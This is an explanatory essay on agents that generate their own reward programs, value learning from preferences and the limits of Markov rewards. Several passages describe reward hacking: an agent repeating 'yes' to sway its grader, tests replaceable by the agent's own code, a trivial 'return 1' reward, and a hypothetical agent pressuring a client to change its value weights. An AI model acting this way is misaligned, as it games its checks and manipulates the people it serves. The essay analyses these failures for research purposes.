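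The hash prevents the agent from copying the answer, but the reward doesn't fully meet the definition of a verified reward, because the agent must also be unable to change it. The system runs the agent's code in the same Python process that holds the list of tests, so an action could replace a test with one that always passes. The code includes an error message for a similar accident, shown when the task data is corrupted, which suggests that the agent may have directly modified the task's attributes. Keeping the tests in a separate process that the agent can't access would be safer.

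Stories have no solution to hash, so the guide uses the yes/no scorer for them. One test checks whether a science fiction story has a clear beginning, and passes if the score is at least 3. In log odds (a − b in the notation above), 3 corresponds to a probability of about 95%. But the December code converts scores to probabilities before returning them, and a probability can't exceed 1, so every story would fail the test. The example probably dates from a version that returned the unconverted score. A mismatch like this is easy to miss because the program runs without an error and returns a plausible answer.

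### Keeping the agent from always rewarding itself

The easiest reward program to satisfy has one line, `return 1`. Pressman acknowledges that an agent that writes and collects its own rewards will end up there unless something outside it ties the rewards to success. His answer is to train the reward programs as well as the actions, in two layers:

1. The agent works through a job, writing action code and a reward program for each intermediate step.
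2. At the end, a verified check scores the whole job. This reward is sparse, but the agent didn't write it.
3. Training gives credit to the reward programs according to the later verified reward, so the generator becomes more likely to write programs that help to complete the job.
4. The scores from those programs then train the action code, step by step, as a dense stand-in for the verified reward.

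Suppose that the agent attempts the dataset job ten times and the verified check passes four of the attempts. Three candidate programs have scored the files halfway through each attempt:

| Program | Score 1, job passed | Score 1, job failed | Score 0, job passed | Score 0, job failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return 1` | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both files load | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 different rows | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

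The first program agrees with the final result in four attempts out of ten, the second in five and the third in nine. If training rewards programs that agree, the generator will learn to write more programs like the third. The action code will then get a useful signal in the middle of the job, long before the verified check runs.

Pressman's description leaves the exact formula open. Once the agent passes nine jobs out of ten, `return 1` will also agree with the result nine times out of ten, so a rule that rewards agreement would bring back the original problem just as the agent became good at its work. The rule has to reward a program for telling successes from failures. In the table, jobs that scored 1 on the third program passed 80% of the time and jobs that scored 0 never did, a gap of 80 percentage points. `return 1` gives every job the same score, so it would get no reward however often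 the agent succeeded.

Long jobs also make it harder to tell which reward programs were good. If an attempt uses 50 programs and yields one verified result, all 50 are judged by that result, so good programs lose credit when the attempt fails and careless ones gain it when the attempt succeeds. These errors average out over many attempts, but verified results are scarce, which is why the agent needed a dense reward.

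The same idea applies to the yes/no scorer. The system can check the answers to some of the scorer's questions within seconds, such as whether a piece of action code will run without errors. Training on those answers should make the scorer's probabilities more accurate, and Pressman hopes to build on such questions to handle ones that can't be checked immediately.

Pressman's main safety claim is that an agent with a well-trained set of reward programs will turn down chances to cheat. An agent that fills the caption field with blanks passes a careless check at step three, but the job fails later, when someone tries to use the dataset. Programs that accept blank captions therefore lose credit, and the agent learns to avoid cheating. For this reason, Pressman would begin training on tasks with verifiable rewards and keep the rewards the agent gives itself small compared with the reward for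 a plan that clearly works. He compares the result to most people's attitude to heroin. They know it would feel good and could make a plan to get some, but they have learned in advance to fear that kind of reward.

He also draws on evolution, which selects for surviving descendants but gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which they encounter every day. This shows that dense rewards can stand in for a sparse one. It also shows that pursuing the dense rewards can stop serving the sparse one, since people now have access to unlimited ice cream and contraception. Pressman replies that ice cream still contains mostly real sugar and fat. That supports the idea that a learner keeps pursuing what its dense rewards originally favoured, but the two-layer scheme also needs the dense rewards to keep tracking the sparse one.

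If the verified check has a flaw, the scheme may make matters worse. Suppose the final test for the dataset counts rows and doesn't check the drawings. The reward programs that best predict success will then be ones that count rows, and training will spread the flaw from the end of the job to every step. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how training shapes what an AI system wants, considers whether this kind of failure comes from fitting a system's desires too closely to its training reward. It also discusses whether developers could stop updating the desires at some point. Pressman's heroin example also suggests a reason to stop, because it depends on attitudes that form before the temptation appears and then resist revision. But his credit rule improves the fit for as long as training continues, and he doesn't say when it should stop.

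### Failures, replies and the missing comparison

Pressman reports that he spent most of the weave-agent's reinforcement learning project fighting Goodhart's law. The agent that wrote "yes" over and over to influence its grader developed from one that repeated the word now and then, as a sort of tic. The repetition raised its scores, so training strengthened the habit. Pressman found that suppressing the early version can keep the later one from developing by removing the gradual path to it. He calls this a "baby gate", because a clever enough planner can still find the shortcut by reasoning. The 2024 specification suggests flipping the questions at random so that "no" is sometimes the good answer, as a defence against models with hidden malicious training. That should also make it useless to write "yes" everywhere.

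Other failures had more to do with competence. According to comments in the December code, earlier versions kept their tasks on a shared board, which the agent did not update unless prompted. It could get stuck retrying one task, and it often tried to mark a task as finished too early, so Pressman added tests that it had to pass first. He also gave up on letting the agent change goals mid-task. In the new version, an agent hands part of a job to a subagent with a description, a time limit and a set of tests, much as a program calls a function. This restores a good deal of stability, because the tests for a task stay fixed from the start even as the programs that check individual steps keep changing.

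*Weave-Agent gets stuck on a wall playing Nethack* (2025), from a month later, is a log of a run in a dungeon game. Pressman's own expectations were modest. The bootstrap guide includes a check for a download button on a web page, but the check only looks for a certain line in the source code, whether or not the button exists. Pressman explains that he wrote it when producing anything related to the objective counted as an achievement, which he says is "still sort of true, really".

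In a later online discussion of a post, Pressman wrote that he was confused by how few people had taken an interest in the idea. The post's author, who favours methods in which an AI system develops its own values, replied that researchers get clearer results sooner by imposing values from outside. He added that the alternative needs things current systems lack, naming better motivational systems and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works. Pressman thought continual learning was closer to the real bottleneck. He had trained a small set of additional weights for the model after every dozen or so runs, and the agent "would slowly improve". But each time he trained on every example he had collected so far, which takes longer as the collection grows.

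Another participant suspected that models lack exposure to real consequences. A model that produces a sloppy dataset may later train on a person's complaint about it without being exposed to what went wrong for the people who used the data. Pressman thought this problem would largely resolve itself, partly because news reports and forum posts about models' mistakes end up in later training data, and partly because a bad early step in a longer task spoils the later ones. The second reason is stronger, because his credit rule also depends on it. But it only applies to damage that shows up before the final check. A wrongly licensed drawing, for example, may cause no trouble until a lawyer's letter arrives a year later.

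A builder's report like Pressman's is good evidence that a system can run and of how it fails. The logs and code show that a language model from 2024 could write its own checks, execute them and continue from the results, and nobody would have predicted the "yes" habit in such detail without running the system. But slow improvement over rounds of training, in one person's runs, doesn't show that the reward programs caused it. The model may have improved simply because it trained on examples of its own work, and it might have done as well with the final check alone.

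Pressman describes no controlled comparison that would separate these explanations. One could test the same model on the same jobs, with equal computation, under five conditions: only the final check, one fixed reward program written by a person, generated programs that never receive credit, generated programs trained by later verified reward, and generated programs with that credit shuffled at random among them. If the agent improved just as quickly with shuffled credit, the second layer of training would not be helping. In Sapora and colleagues' method, the language model infers the reward code from an expert's demonstrations, so their results don't settle whether an agent can learn to write useful rewards for itself during a job.

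## The case for treating generated rewards as guesses about what people want

Pressman's training scheme gives credit to reward programs that predict whether a job will pass its final check. The person who ordered the dataset may also care about things no check covers, such as the quality of the drawings. On the third view, there is a fact about what this person wants, and the agent should keep several programs, give each a probability of matching that fact, and revise the probabilities as it learns more.

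### A weighted sum of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described an agent of this kind, now usually called a value learner. It chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σₕ P(h | a) Σᵤ P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a* next. Each U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given the evidence in h. The inner sum scores a history by averaging over the candidates, and the outer sum averages those scores over the histories that might follow the action. With only one candidate, the formula describes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

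The probabilities in the inner sum are the ones the agent would have after seeing the whole history. This gives the agent a reason to ask questions, because it can predict that it will do better in histories where it has found out what the person wants. However, the formula doesn't specify where the candidates come from or how an observation should change their probabilities. A language model can supply candidates by writing programs, but the agent still needs a way to weigh them.

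### Drawing, averaging and the worst case

Suppose the generator has written three programs for the dataset job. Program r1 mainly rewards size, r2 gives nothing to a dataset with doubtful licences, and r3 also gives nothing to one that went over budget. The agent gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and its planner has found three plans.

| Plan | r1 (0.5) | r2 (0.3) | r3 (0.2) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
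|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large, doubtful licences | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| B: licensed, over budget | 6 | 7 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| C: small, licensed, cheap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

If the agent draws one program at random according to the weights, as in Pressman's procedure, it picks A half the time. If it averages the scores, as in Dewey's formula, it picks B by a narrow margin. If it looks only at each plan's lowest score, it picks C.

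Drawing makes some sense when the agent will repeat a job many times and see the results, since every program gets tried occasionally. When somebody is about to publish a single dataset, drawing leaves it to chance whether the licences matter. Averaging uses all the information in the table, but it treats an even chance of 10 points or 0 as equal to a certain 5. The worst-case rule protects against disasters but ignores the weights, so it would still pick C if r3 had a weight of one in a million.

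### A written reward as an observation

People also guess when they write rewards by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the function literally will drive straight through lava.

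A reward function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour everywhere Alice tested the robot. The function she wrote is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a formula for the probability that a designer writes the reward w̃ when the true reward is w*:

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M])

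M is the environment the designer had in mind, and E is an expected value. The number β measures the designer's skill, so a high β means Alice almost always writes a reward that works well in M. Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each possible true reward, given the one she wrote.

The calculation takes a lot of computation because it compares Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One approximation is to work out how the robot would behave in M under Alice's reward, and then treat that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times. Her reward is then taken to describe good behaviour only on dirt and grass.

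The researchers tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the hardest versions, the robot had only 50 raw numbers describing each square and no lava detector. Robots that inferred a range of possible rewards and planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that optimised the written reward. All the methods did worse when a classifier labelled the terrain first, because it could mistake lava for the target.

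In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The dataset agent has a similar problem with licences. If the label "CC0" was accurate in every archive its writer had in mind, a program that reads the label and one that checks the source's terms are equally well supported. A cautious agent would then use only drawings that pass both checks.

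Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed the worst-case rule because averaging over the possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and the robot drives through it again. But the worst-case rule also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential.

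The rewards in their grid maps were weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only a set of possible true rewards over which Bayesian inference is feasible, so in principle the set could contain programs. Having a language model write the reward requires a bigger change. Alice knows what she wants, even if she can't put all of it into a formula, but the generator can only infer this from its prompt and training. The person's request, made with certain cases in mind, should therefore be treated as the observation, and each generated program as one interpretation of it.

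### Learning from a comparison

Suppose the agent describes plans A and B to the person who ordered the dataset, who prefers B. A common way to use such an answer is a logistic choice model, in which people usually choose the option they value more, and do so more reliably when the gap is larger:

P(B over A | r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (r(B) − r(A))))

The slope of 0.5 determines how quickly choices become reliable as the gap grows. The agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability that program assigned to the actual answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

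| Program | Weight before | Probability of choosing B | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.060 | 0.13 |
| r2 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.291 | 0.65 |
| r3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.22 |

Averaging now picks B, with 5.3 points against 4.0 for C and 1.3 for A. Drawing picks B about 65% of the time. The worst-case rule still picks C, because the answer didn't eliminate any program. The answer also gave no information about the budget, since r3 gives both plans zero.

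We can calculate the value of asking from the same numbers. If the person had preferred A, the agent would have chosen A, with an expected score of 8.0. The agent's expected score, weighted by the probabilities of the two possible answers, is 6.8 if it asks first and 5.1 if it acts without asking. An agent that averages should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.7 points to ask.

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, use a language model to set the starting weights. In one of their tasks, a user describes a journey in ordinary words, such as a weekend drive with the family to enjoy the countryside. The system prompts a language model several times to put numbers on ten concepts, including safety, scenery and speed. It treats sets of numbers close to the model's answers as more probable, then shows the user pairs of routes and updates the probabilities with the logistic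 model above. The user can also explain a choice, and the explanation changes the language model's part of the calculation:

P(ω | comparisons, language) ∝ P(comparisons | ω) × P(ω | language)

Each ω is a list of weights on the concepts, and a route's score is the weighted sum of how well it satisfies each concept. Mahmud and colleagues compared their system with B-REX, which learns from comparisons alone, on route planning and on a simulated household robot. The table gives results after five comparisons. Accuracy is the share of new comparisons each system predicted correctly, and extra cost is how much worse its plans were than plans made with the user's true preferences.

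| System | Routes: accuracy | Routes: extra cost | Household: accuracy | Household: extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only (B-REX) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| With Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| With GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| With GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 3.90 |

Language clearly helped when there were few comparisons, although B-REX began to catch up in accuracy as more were added. On the household task, GPT-4o-mini predicted choices about as well as B-REX, but its plans had nearly three times the extra cost because it had badly misread some of the instructions. A set of preferences can therefore be right about most pairs of plans that someone compares and still lead a planner to choose a bad plan.

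Most of the benefit seems to have come from reading the instructions. The relative sizes of the weights hardly changed as comparisons came in, and Mahmud and colleagues suggest the comparisons mainly calibrated their overall size. But doubling every weight doesn't change which route scores highest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a language model can make a good first guess than that an agent can correct its guess when it is wrong.

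This early work also relied on simulated users, whose instructions came from templates and whose choices followed known weights. Their preferences were sums of ready-made concepts, which are much simpler than the programs a language model could write freely.

The system can also choose poor questions. It scores a question by how uncertain the answer is under each candidate ω, averaged over the candidates. This favours pairs that are nearly equal under every candidate, which people also find hard to compare. In the dataset example, it would ask about B and C. Asking about A and C, where the programs give sharply different answers, would provide nearly three times as much information about which program is right. Mahmud and colleagues partly corrected the problem by having a language model predict which questions a user could answer, which raised the share of answerable questions in route planning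 from 43% to 58%.

Later systems change different parts of this design. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) picks the question whose answer should provide the most information about the weights. It assumes little about the weights that are still uncertain and holds the others nearly fixed, so its questions focus on the uncertain ones. *QuickLAP* (2025) uses language itself as evidence. When someone tells a car to "slow down near schools", a language model infers that the remark is about speed and that the speaker implicitly accepts the route and lane.

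*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a language model to write reward functions for a racing game. Its method discards functions that agree poorly with a stored set of preferences, then trains a driver on each of the rest. A model that can process video compares the drivers, and a person comments on the best one. This comes closer to weighing whole programs, but most of the stored preferences are another model's guesses about what people would prefer.

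### When people want different things

The programs can also disagree because several people want different things, not only because the agent is unsure what one person wants. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends weekly health messages to mothers. In their simulations, health workers could call 210 of 2,100 mothers each week to encourage them to listen. Choosing whom to call is known as a restless bandit problem, because a mother's engagement can change even when she isn't called.

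A health worker might ask the system to prioritise mothers with low incomes and also older mothers. A language model writes 20 reward functions in Python, and the system simulates the calls that each would lead to. It then scores every function separately on each part of the request. In effect, the parts of the request are voters and the reward functions are candidates. The user picks one of three rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences:

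- The utilitarian rule picks the function with the highest total score.
- The Nash rule picks the one with the highest product of scores.
- The egalitarian rule picks the one whose lowest score is highest.

Verma and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one in which the language model also picks the winner. The table gives the summed percentage change in benefit to the groups each request prioritised, using the utilitarian rule. The last column shows unintended changes in who benefits, such as a shift away from educated mothers when the request mentioned only income.

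| Who picks | Instructed to avoid unintended shifts? | Change for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | +6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Utilitarian rule | No | +13.1 | 0.316 |
| Utilitarian rule | Yes | +15.4 | 0.099 |

The language model could write good candidate reward functions but chose poorly among them, especially when the request had several parts. It sometimes picked a function that was worse for both groups than another candidate. The real gains from calling mothers may differ from these figures, because the data contained too few calls to estimate their effects, and the researchers generated those effects artificially.

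They also proved that moderate errors in the scores cause a limited loss. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen function falls short of the best by at most 1 − α². With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

These rules find a compromise, so the winner shouldn't be read as the most probable account of what people want. The client can resolve the disagreement between r2 and r3 by saying whether the budget is strict, but low-income mothers and older mothers will still compete for the same 210 calls whatever the client says. An agent that mistakes a conflict between people for uncertainty about one person will keep gathering evidence about a question that evidence can't settle and someone has to decide.

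### Scores without a common scale

Averaging assumes that a point from r1 is worth the same as a point from r2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't justify this assumption, because it doesn't fix the zero or the unit of each utility function. If r1's scores were all 10% higher, r1 would still rank the plans the same way, but A would win the average by 5.5 to 5.4. The worst-case rule has the same problem. Adding 5 points to all of r3's scores makes B's lowest score 5 and C's 4, so the rule switches from C to B. Drawing one program avoids the problem because it uses only that program's ranking.

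Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this problem in their own planner and concluded that rewards need a reference point. They tried measuring every reward relative to the robot's starting position, its typical behaviour in training, and the other available routes. Typical behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The researchers expected the right reference point to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline as one way to plan cautiously.

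A reference point sets the zero of a program's scale but not the size of its units. Verma and colleagues rescale some of their scores so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the dataset example, this gives average scores of 0.50 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.37 for C, so the agent would choose A, the plan with doubtful licences. Rescaling gives every program's scores the same range, which is a reasonable way to treat voters but has little to do with how much is at stake if a program is right.

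A more promising reply is to have every program score plans in a unit that means something outside the program, such as how many dollars the client would pay for the result. The generator may still get the amounts wrong, but a person can dispute them. Comparisons also help somewhat, because larger gaps between scores in the logistic model predict more consistent choices. If r1's scores were twice as large, the client's predicted chance of choosing B over A would be 2% instead of 12%. That prediction can be tested, although people can also be very consistent about things that hardly matter to them.

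### When the right program is missing

The agent can only shift weight among the programs it has. Suppose ten people independently prefer B to A, all because A is full of duplicates, which none of the three programs checks. The agent would give r2 a weight of 99.9% and conclude that these people care about licences. Because r2 predicts their answers very well, the agent would see no sign of its mistake and have little reason to ask anything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work unless the set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. Sampling more programs from the same generator may not help either, since they can share the same omission.

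One remedy is to look for what the evidence doesn't cover and ask about it. Soares (2015) argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a safe value learner would need to do this, but that it is difficult to tell which gaps matter. A system might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about hills, and reach the important question long after its operators have lost interest. Language models have made it easier to pick out the gaps that matter, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. A model could suggest that the client is likely to care about duplicates, and propose showing the client two versions of B that differ only in that respect.

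*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers another remedy. It argues that people's values support and explain each other, so a system can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, a client who wants the licences checked because of a past lawsuit probably also cares about the privacy of anyone named in the captions. An agent could infer that connection from the client's reasons, but not from a bare list of scores. Inferring values this way should help an agent write better candidates, though the right one may still be missing.

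### What counts as evidence

The update from 0.3 to 0.65 depended on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value. If the agent assumed that they tend to choose the opposite, the same preference for B would raise r1 to 0.80. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't show which assumption is right. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner that turns it into actions. A client who always buys licensed drawings may want them and choose well, may want unlicensed ones and choose badly every time, or may want nothing and buy licensed ones out of habit.

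Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't work here, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, and some absurd explanations are shorter than the sensible one. An agent therefore needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their values, and it can't learn all of these by watching people.

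Part of the reply is that people already share many such assumptions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built some of them into a model that allows for false beliefs and temptation. In one example, a person on the way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Over three outings, the person eats doughnuts twice and reaches the café once. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, while theirs gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar routes, the explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings. This agreement between the model and people's explanations is encouraging, but the researchers had to specify each departure from rationality themselves, and people depart from it in many other ways.

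Language is another kind of evidence, and it raises the same issue. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) assumes that the agent has a verifier that checks whether a remark is consistent with each hypothesis about the reward. If a client complains that "half of these are the same cat", the verifier should reject a reward program that gives the dataset full marks. A language model could probably handle that complaint. It would have more trouble with a client who says "fine" out of politeness, because how strongly "fine" indicates approval depends on the client.

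Dewey's formula makes the choice of rule especially important, because the agent plans with the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose the rule moves most of the weight to r1 whenever the client sends a message saying that licences don't matter. The agent could then raise its expected score by pressing the client to send one, since plan A is worth 10 points under r1. A sound rule would remove this incentive. If the client would have given in to the pressure whatever they wanted, the message is no evidence about their wishes and should not change the weights.

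## What reward programs can and cannot express

An agent can act on evidence about a client's wishes, however good, only if one of its reward programs can express those wishes. Programs can represent some preferences that the standard reward functions of reinforcement learning cannot, but none that utility functions cannot. Pressman's case for generated rewards encourages the broader claim that programs can represent preferences that other forms cannot.

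### A goal that no Markov reward fits

Suppose the dataset agent alternates between its two files, captioning a training drawing, then a validation drawing, and so on. It can write each caption in English or French. The client accepts either language, as long as both files use the same one. The state includes which file comes next, but no information about the captions the agent has already written.

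The agent has four policies to choose from. EF, for example, means English for the training file and French for the validation file. EE and FF are acceptable, while EF and FE are not. A Markov reward attaches a number to each combination of file and language, so the value of a policy is the sum of a part earned on the training file (a) and a part earned on the validation file (b):

- Value(EE) = a(E) + b(E)
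- Value(FF) = a(F) + b(F)
- Value(EF) = a(E) + b(F)
- Value(FE) = a(F) + b(E)

Discounting changes the size of the parts but not how they add up. For any rewards, Value(EE) + Value(FF) = Value(EF) + Value(FE), because both sides contain the same four parts. If the good policies, EE and FF, both had higher values than the bad ones, EF and FE, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can express what the client wants.

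A designer might settle for giving one point per English caption. A pair of captions then gets 2 points for EE, 1 for EF or FE, and 0 for FF, so the agent chooses EE, which satisfies the client. But if the training drawings have French captions that the agent can't replace, it has to choose between FF and FE. It chooses FE because that gets the higher reward, but FE is the mixture that the client ruled out.

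Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and requires the agent to take a different action in each. In another, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. The result holds whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories.

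Abel and colleagues wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting they tried. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the policies in a set were less alike.

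A program that reads the history needs only one line for the caption goal:

```python
def reward(history) -> float:
    return float(len({step.language for step in history}) == 1)
```

The reward program records the languages used so far and returns 1 at each step while there is only one. The sequences EE and FF therefore receive 1 at every step, while EF and FE receive 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards.

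The program succeeds because it reads more than the current file and language, not because it is code. A Python function given only those two inputs would fail just as the Markov reward does. If the state recorded which language the agent used first, a Markov reward could express the goal too.

### The fifth axiom

The fifth axiom that Bowling and colleagues add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four is called temporal γ-indifference. Preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories satisfy all five if and only if expected utility represents them and the utility has this form:

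u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is a single step and h is the history that follows it. The reward r and the discount γ depend only on that step, and γ lies between 0 and 1. The fifth axiom means that putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t). The added step can shrink the difference, remove it or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge or reverse it.

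The client's preference about captions breaks this rule. After an English training caption, the client prefers an English validation caption to a French one. Under the rule, the first step can't reverse a preference, so the client must also prefer the English validation caption on its own. But by the same reasoning, after a French training caption, the client must prefer the French one.

If a reward program can read the whole history, the preferences it expresses don't have to satisfy the fifth axiom, but they still satisfy the other four, which are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. This is because an agent that maximises the expected total score from a fixed program has that total as its utility function over histories.

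Requiring independence excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a client who orders many datasets will accept any plan whose expected cost is at most $1,000, and among those plans wants the best expected quality. The client then prefers a modest dataset that costs $1,000 to a good one that costs $1,100. If a coin toss decides whether the job goes ahead, and nothing is spent if it doesn't, the expected costs fall to $500 and $550. Both plans are now within the limit, so the client prefers the good dataset. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example of the same conflict.

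No program that scores one history at a time can express this client's wishes if the planner averages the scores. Such a program can express the original limit, that each job must cost less than $1,000, because the record of a single job shows whether the agent kept to it. To enforce a limit on the average, either the planner would have to treat it as a separate constraint, or the program would have to read all the possible outcomes together with their probabilities.

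In another example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Suppose its designer wants to limit risk and values the average total minus three times the variance. Always adding 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a value of 0.75. Adding the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a value of 1, but the agent has to remember the first number to do this. A program that reads the history can produce this policy by rewarding only a total of exactly 1. The designer would need a different program for a different game, because variance depends on the whole range of outcomes rather than any single one.

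A single score also can't represent two options as incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) gives the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which someone may be unable to measure on the same scale. A bin of programs can leave some options unranked, as in the example of the three archives, but once the agent averages the programs or draws one of them, it ranks every option again.

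### Reward machines

A planner has more situations to evaluate when a reward can depend on the whole history. With a Markov reward, the planner in the caption example has only two, one for each file. If every history counts as a separate situation, 20 captions produce more than a million situations.

Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed a middle way. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that moves between them as events happen. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one for delivering mail that has just two states, one for before the agent has collected the mail and one for after. The caption goal needs four:

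| Internal state | English caption | French caption |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pay 1, go to English | Pay 1, go to French |
| English | Pay 1, stay | Pay 0, go to Mixed |
| French | Pay 0, go to Mixed | Pay 1, stay |
| Mixed | Pay 0, stay | Pay 0, stay |

The planner then evaluates at most eight situations, since each of the two files can occur with each internal state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) likewise describes the machine as the memory needed to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. Toro Icarte and Klassen also give the learning algorithm access to the machine, so it can split a task into stages or work out what an action would have earned in a different internal state. In their experiments, this helped agents learn from less experience.

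A finite automaton can follow sequences, loops and conditions, but it can't count without limit. It can't check that two files have the same number of rows if the files can be any length, because it would need a separate state for every possible difference in row count. It also can't check that a file is valid JSON by reading one character at a time, because JSON allows brackets to be nested to any depth. It therefore can't perform even the first check in the dozen-line dataset program.

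Researchers have extended the machines to handle such cases. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a form of memory that can track nested brackets. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language with built-in memory to write rewards that depend on counts. A further extension lets the reward be any function of everything that has happened so far, and a reward program in Python is a function of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) objects to an earlier proposal for such an extension because it would make the machine redundant, since a suitable function could compute the reward by itself.

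For jobs of limited size, the length of the description is usually what matters. If two files can have at most 1,000 rows each, a machine with 2,001 states can track the difference between their row counts. But if a driver wants to park once in every space of a 100-space car park, a machine needs a separate state for each possible set of used spaces. That takes 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about a one followed by 30 zeros. A program can instead keep a list of used spaces and check whether it contains all 100.

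These formats can't all be ranked from least to most expressive. Linear temporal logic is a language for stating conditions over time, such as "the agent eventually reaches A". *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this logic and Markov rewards can each produce rankings of policies that the other can't. A general-purpose programming language can be used to reproduce either of them, but the planner may lose the shortcuts that made the simpler format worth using.

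### Boredom

Pressman uses boredom as a test case in *varieties of doom*. He says von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory can't model it, but Savage's later theory can.

Suppose the client looks at two drawings a day. She likes a cat followed by a dog as much as a dog followed by a cat, and prefers either to two cats or two dogs. If every cat gets one fixed score and every dog another, the two varied days have the same total score as the two repetitive days, so the varied days can't both score higher than the repetitive ones. The caption argument works the same way, with consistency in place of variety. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* contains a ranking with this pattern, which reward machines can produce but Markov rewards can't. Pressman's complaint is therefore correct about scores given to each drawing separately.

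Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows for an agent that gets bored, because it leaves open what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is a whole day, varied days can have a utility of 1 and repetitive days a utility of 0. An agent that ranks its options by expected utility then satisfies all four axioms and still gets bored. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes this idea to its limit by treating the full history as the state, which makes it possible to compare the same future after a traumatic past and after an elating one.

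Savage's theory has no advantage here. Although it ties consequences to states of the world, its axioms require the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state. A client who prefers a cat drawing to a dog drawing in one state must prefer it in all the others, however full the folder is. Savage needed a restriction of this kind to separate desires from beliefs, because someone who bets heavily on rain may think rain is likely or may have more use for money when it rains.

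We can therefore represent a Savage agent's boredom only by changing the description of the consequence from "a cat" to "yet another cat". The same change works in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Economists later developed theories with state-dependent utility, which drop the restriction but depart from Savage's axioms.

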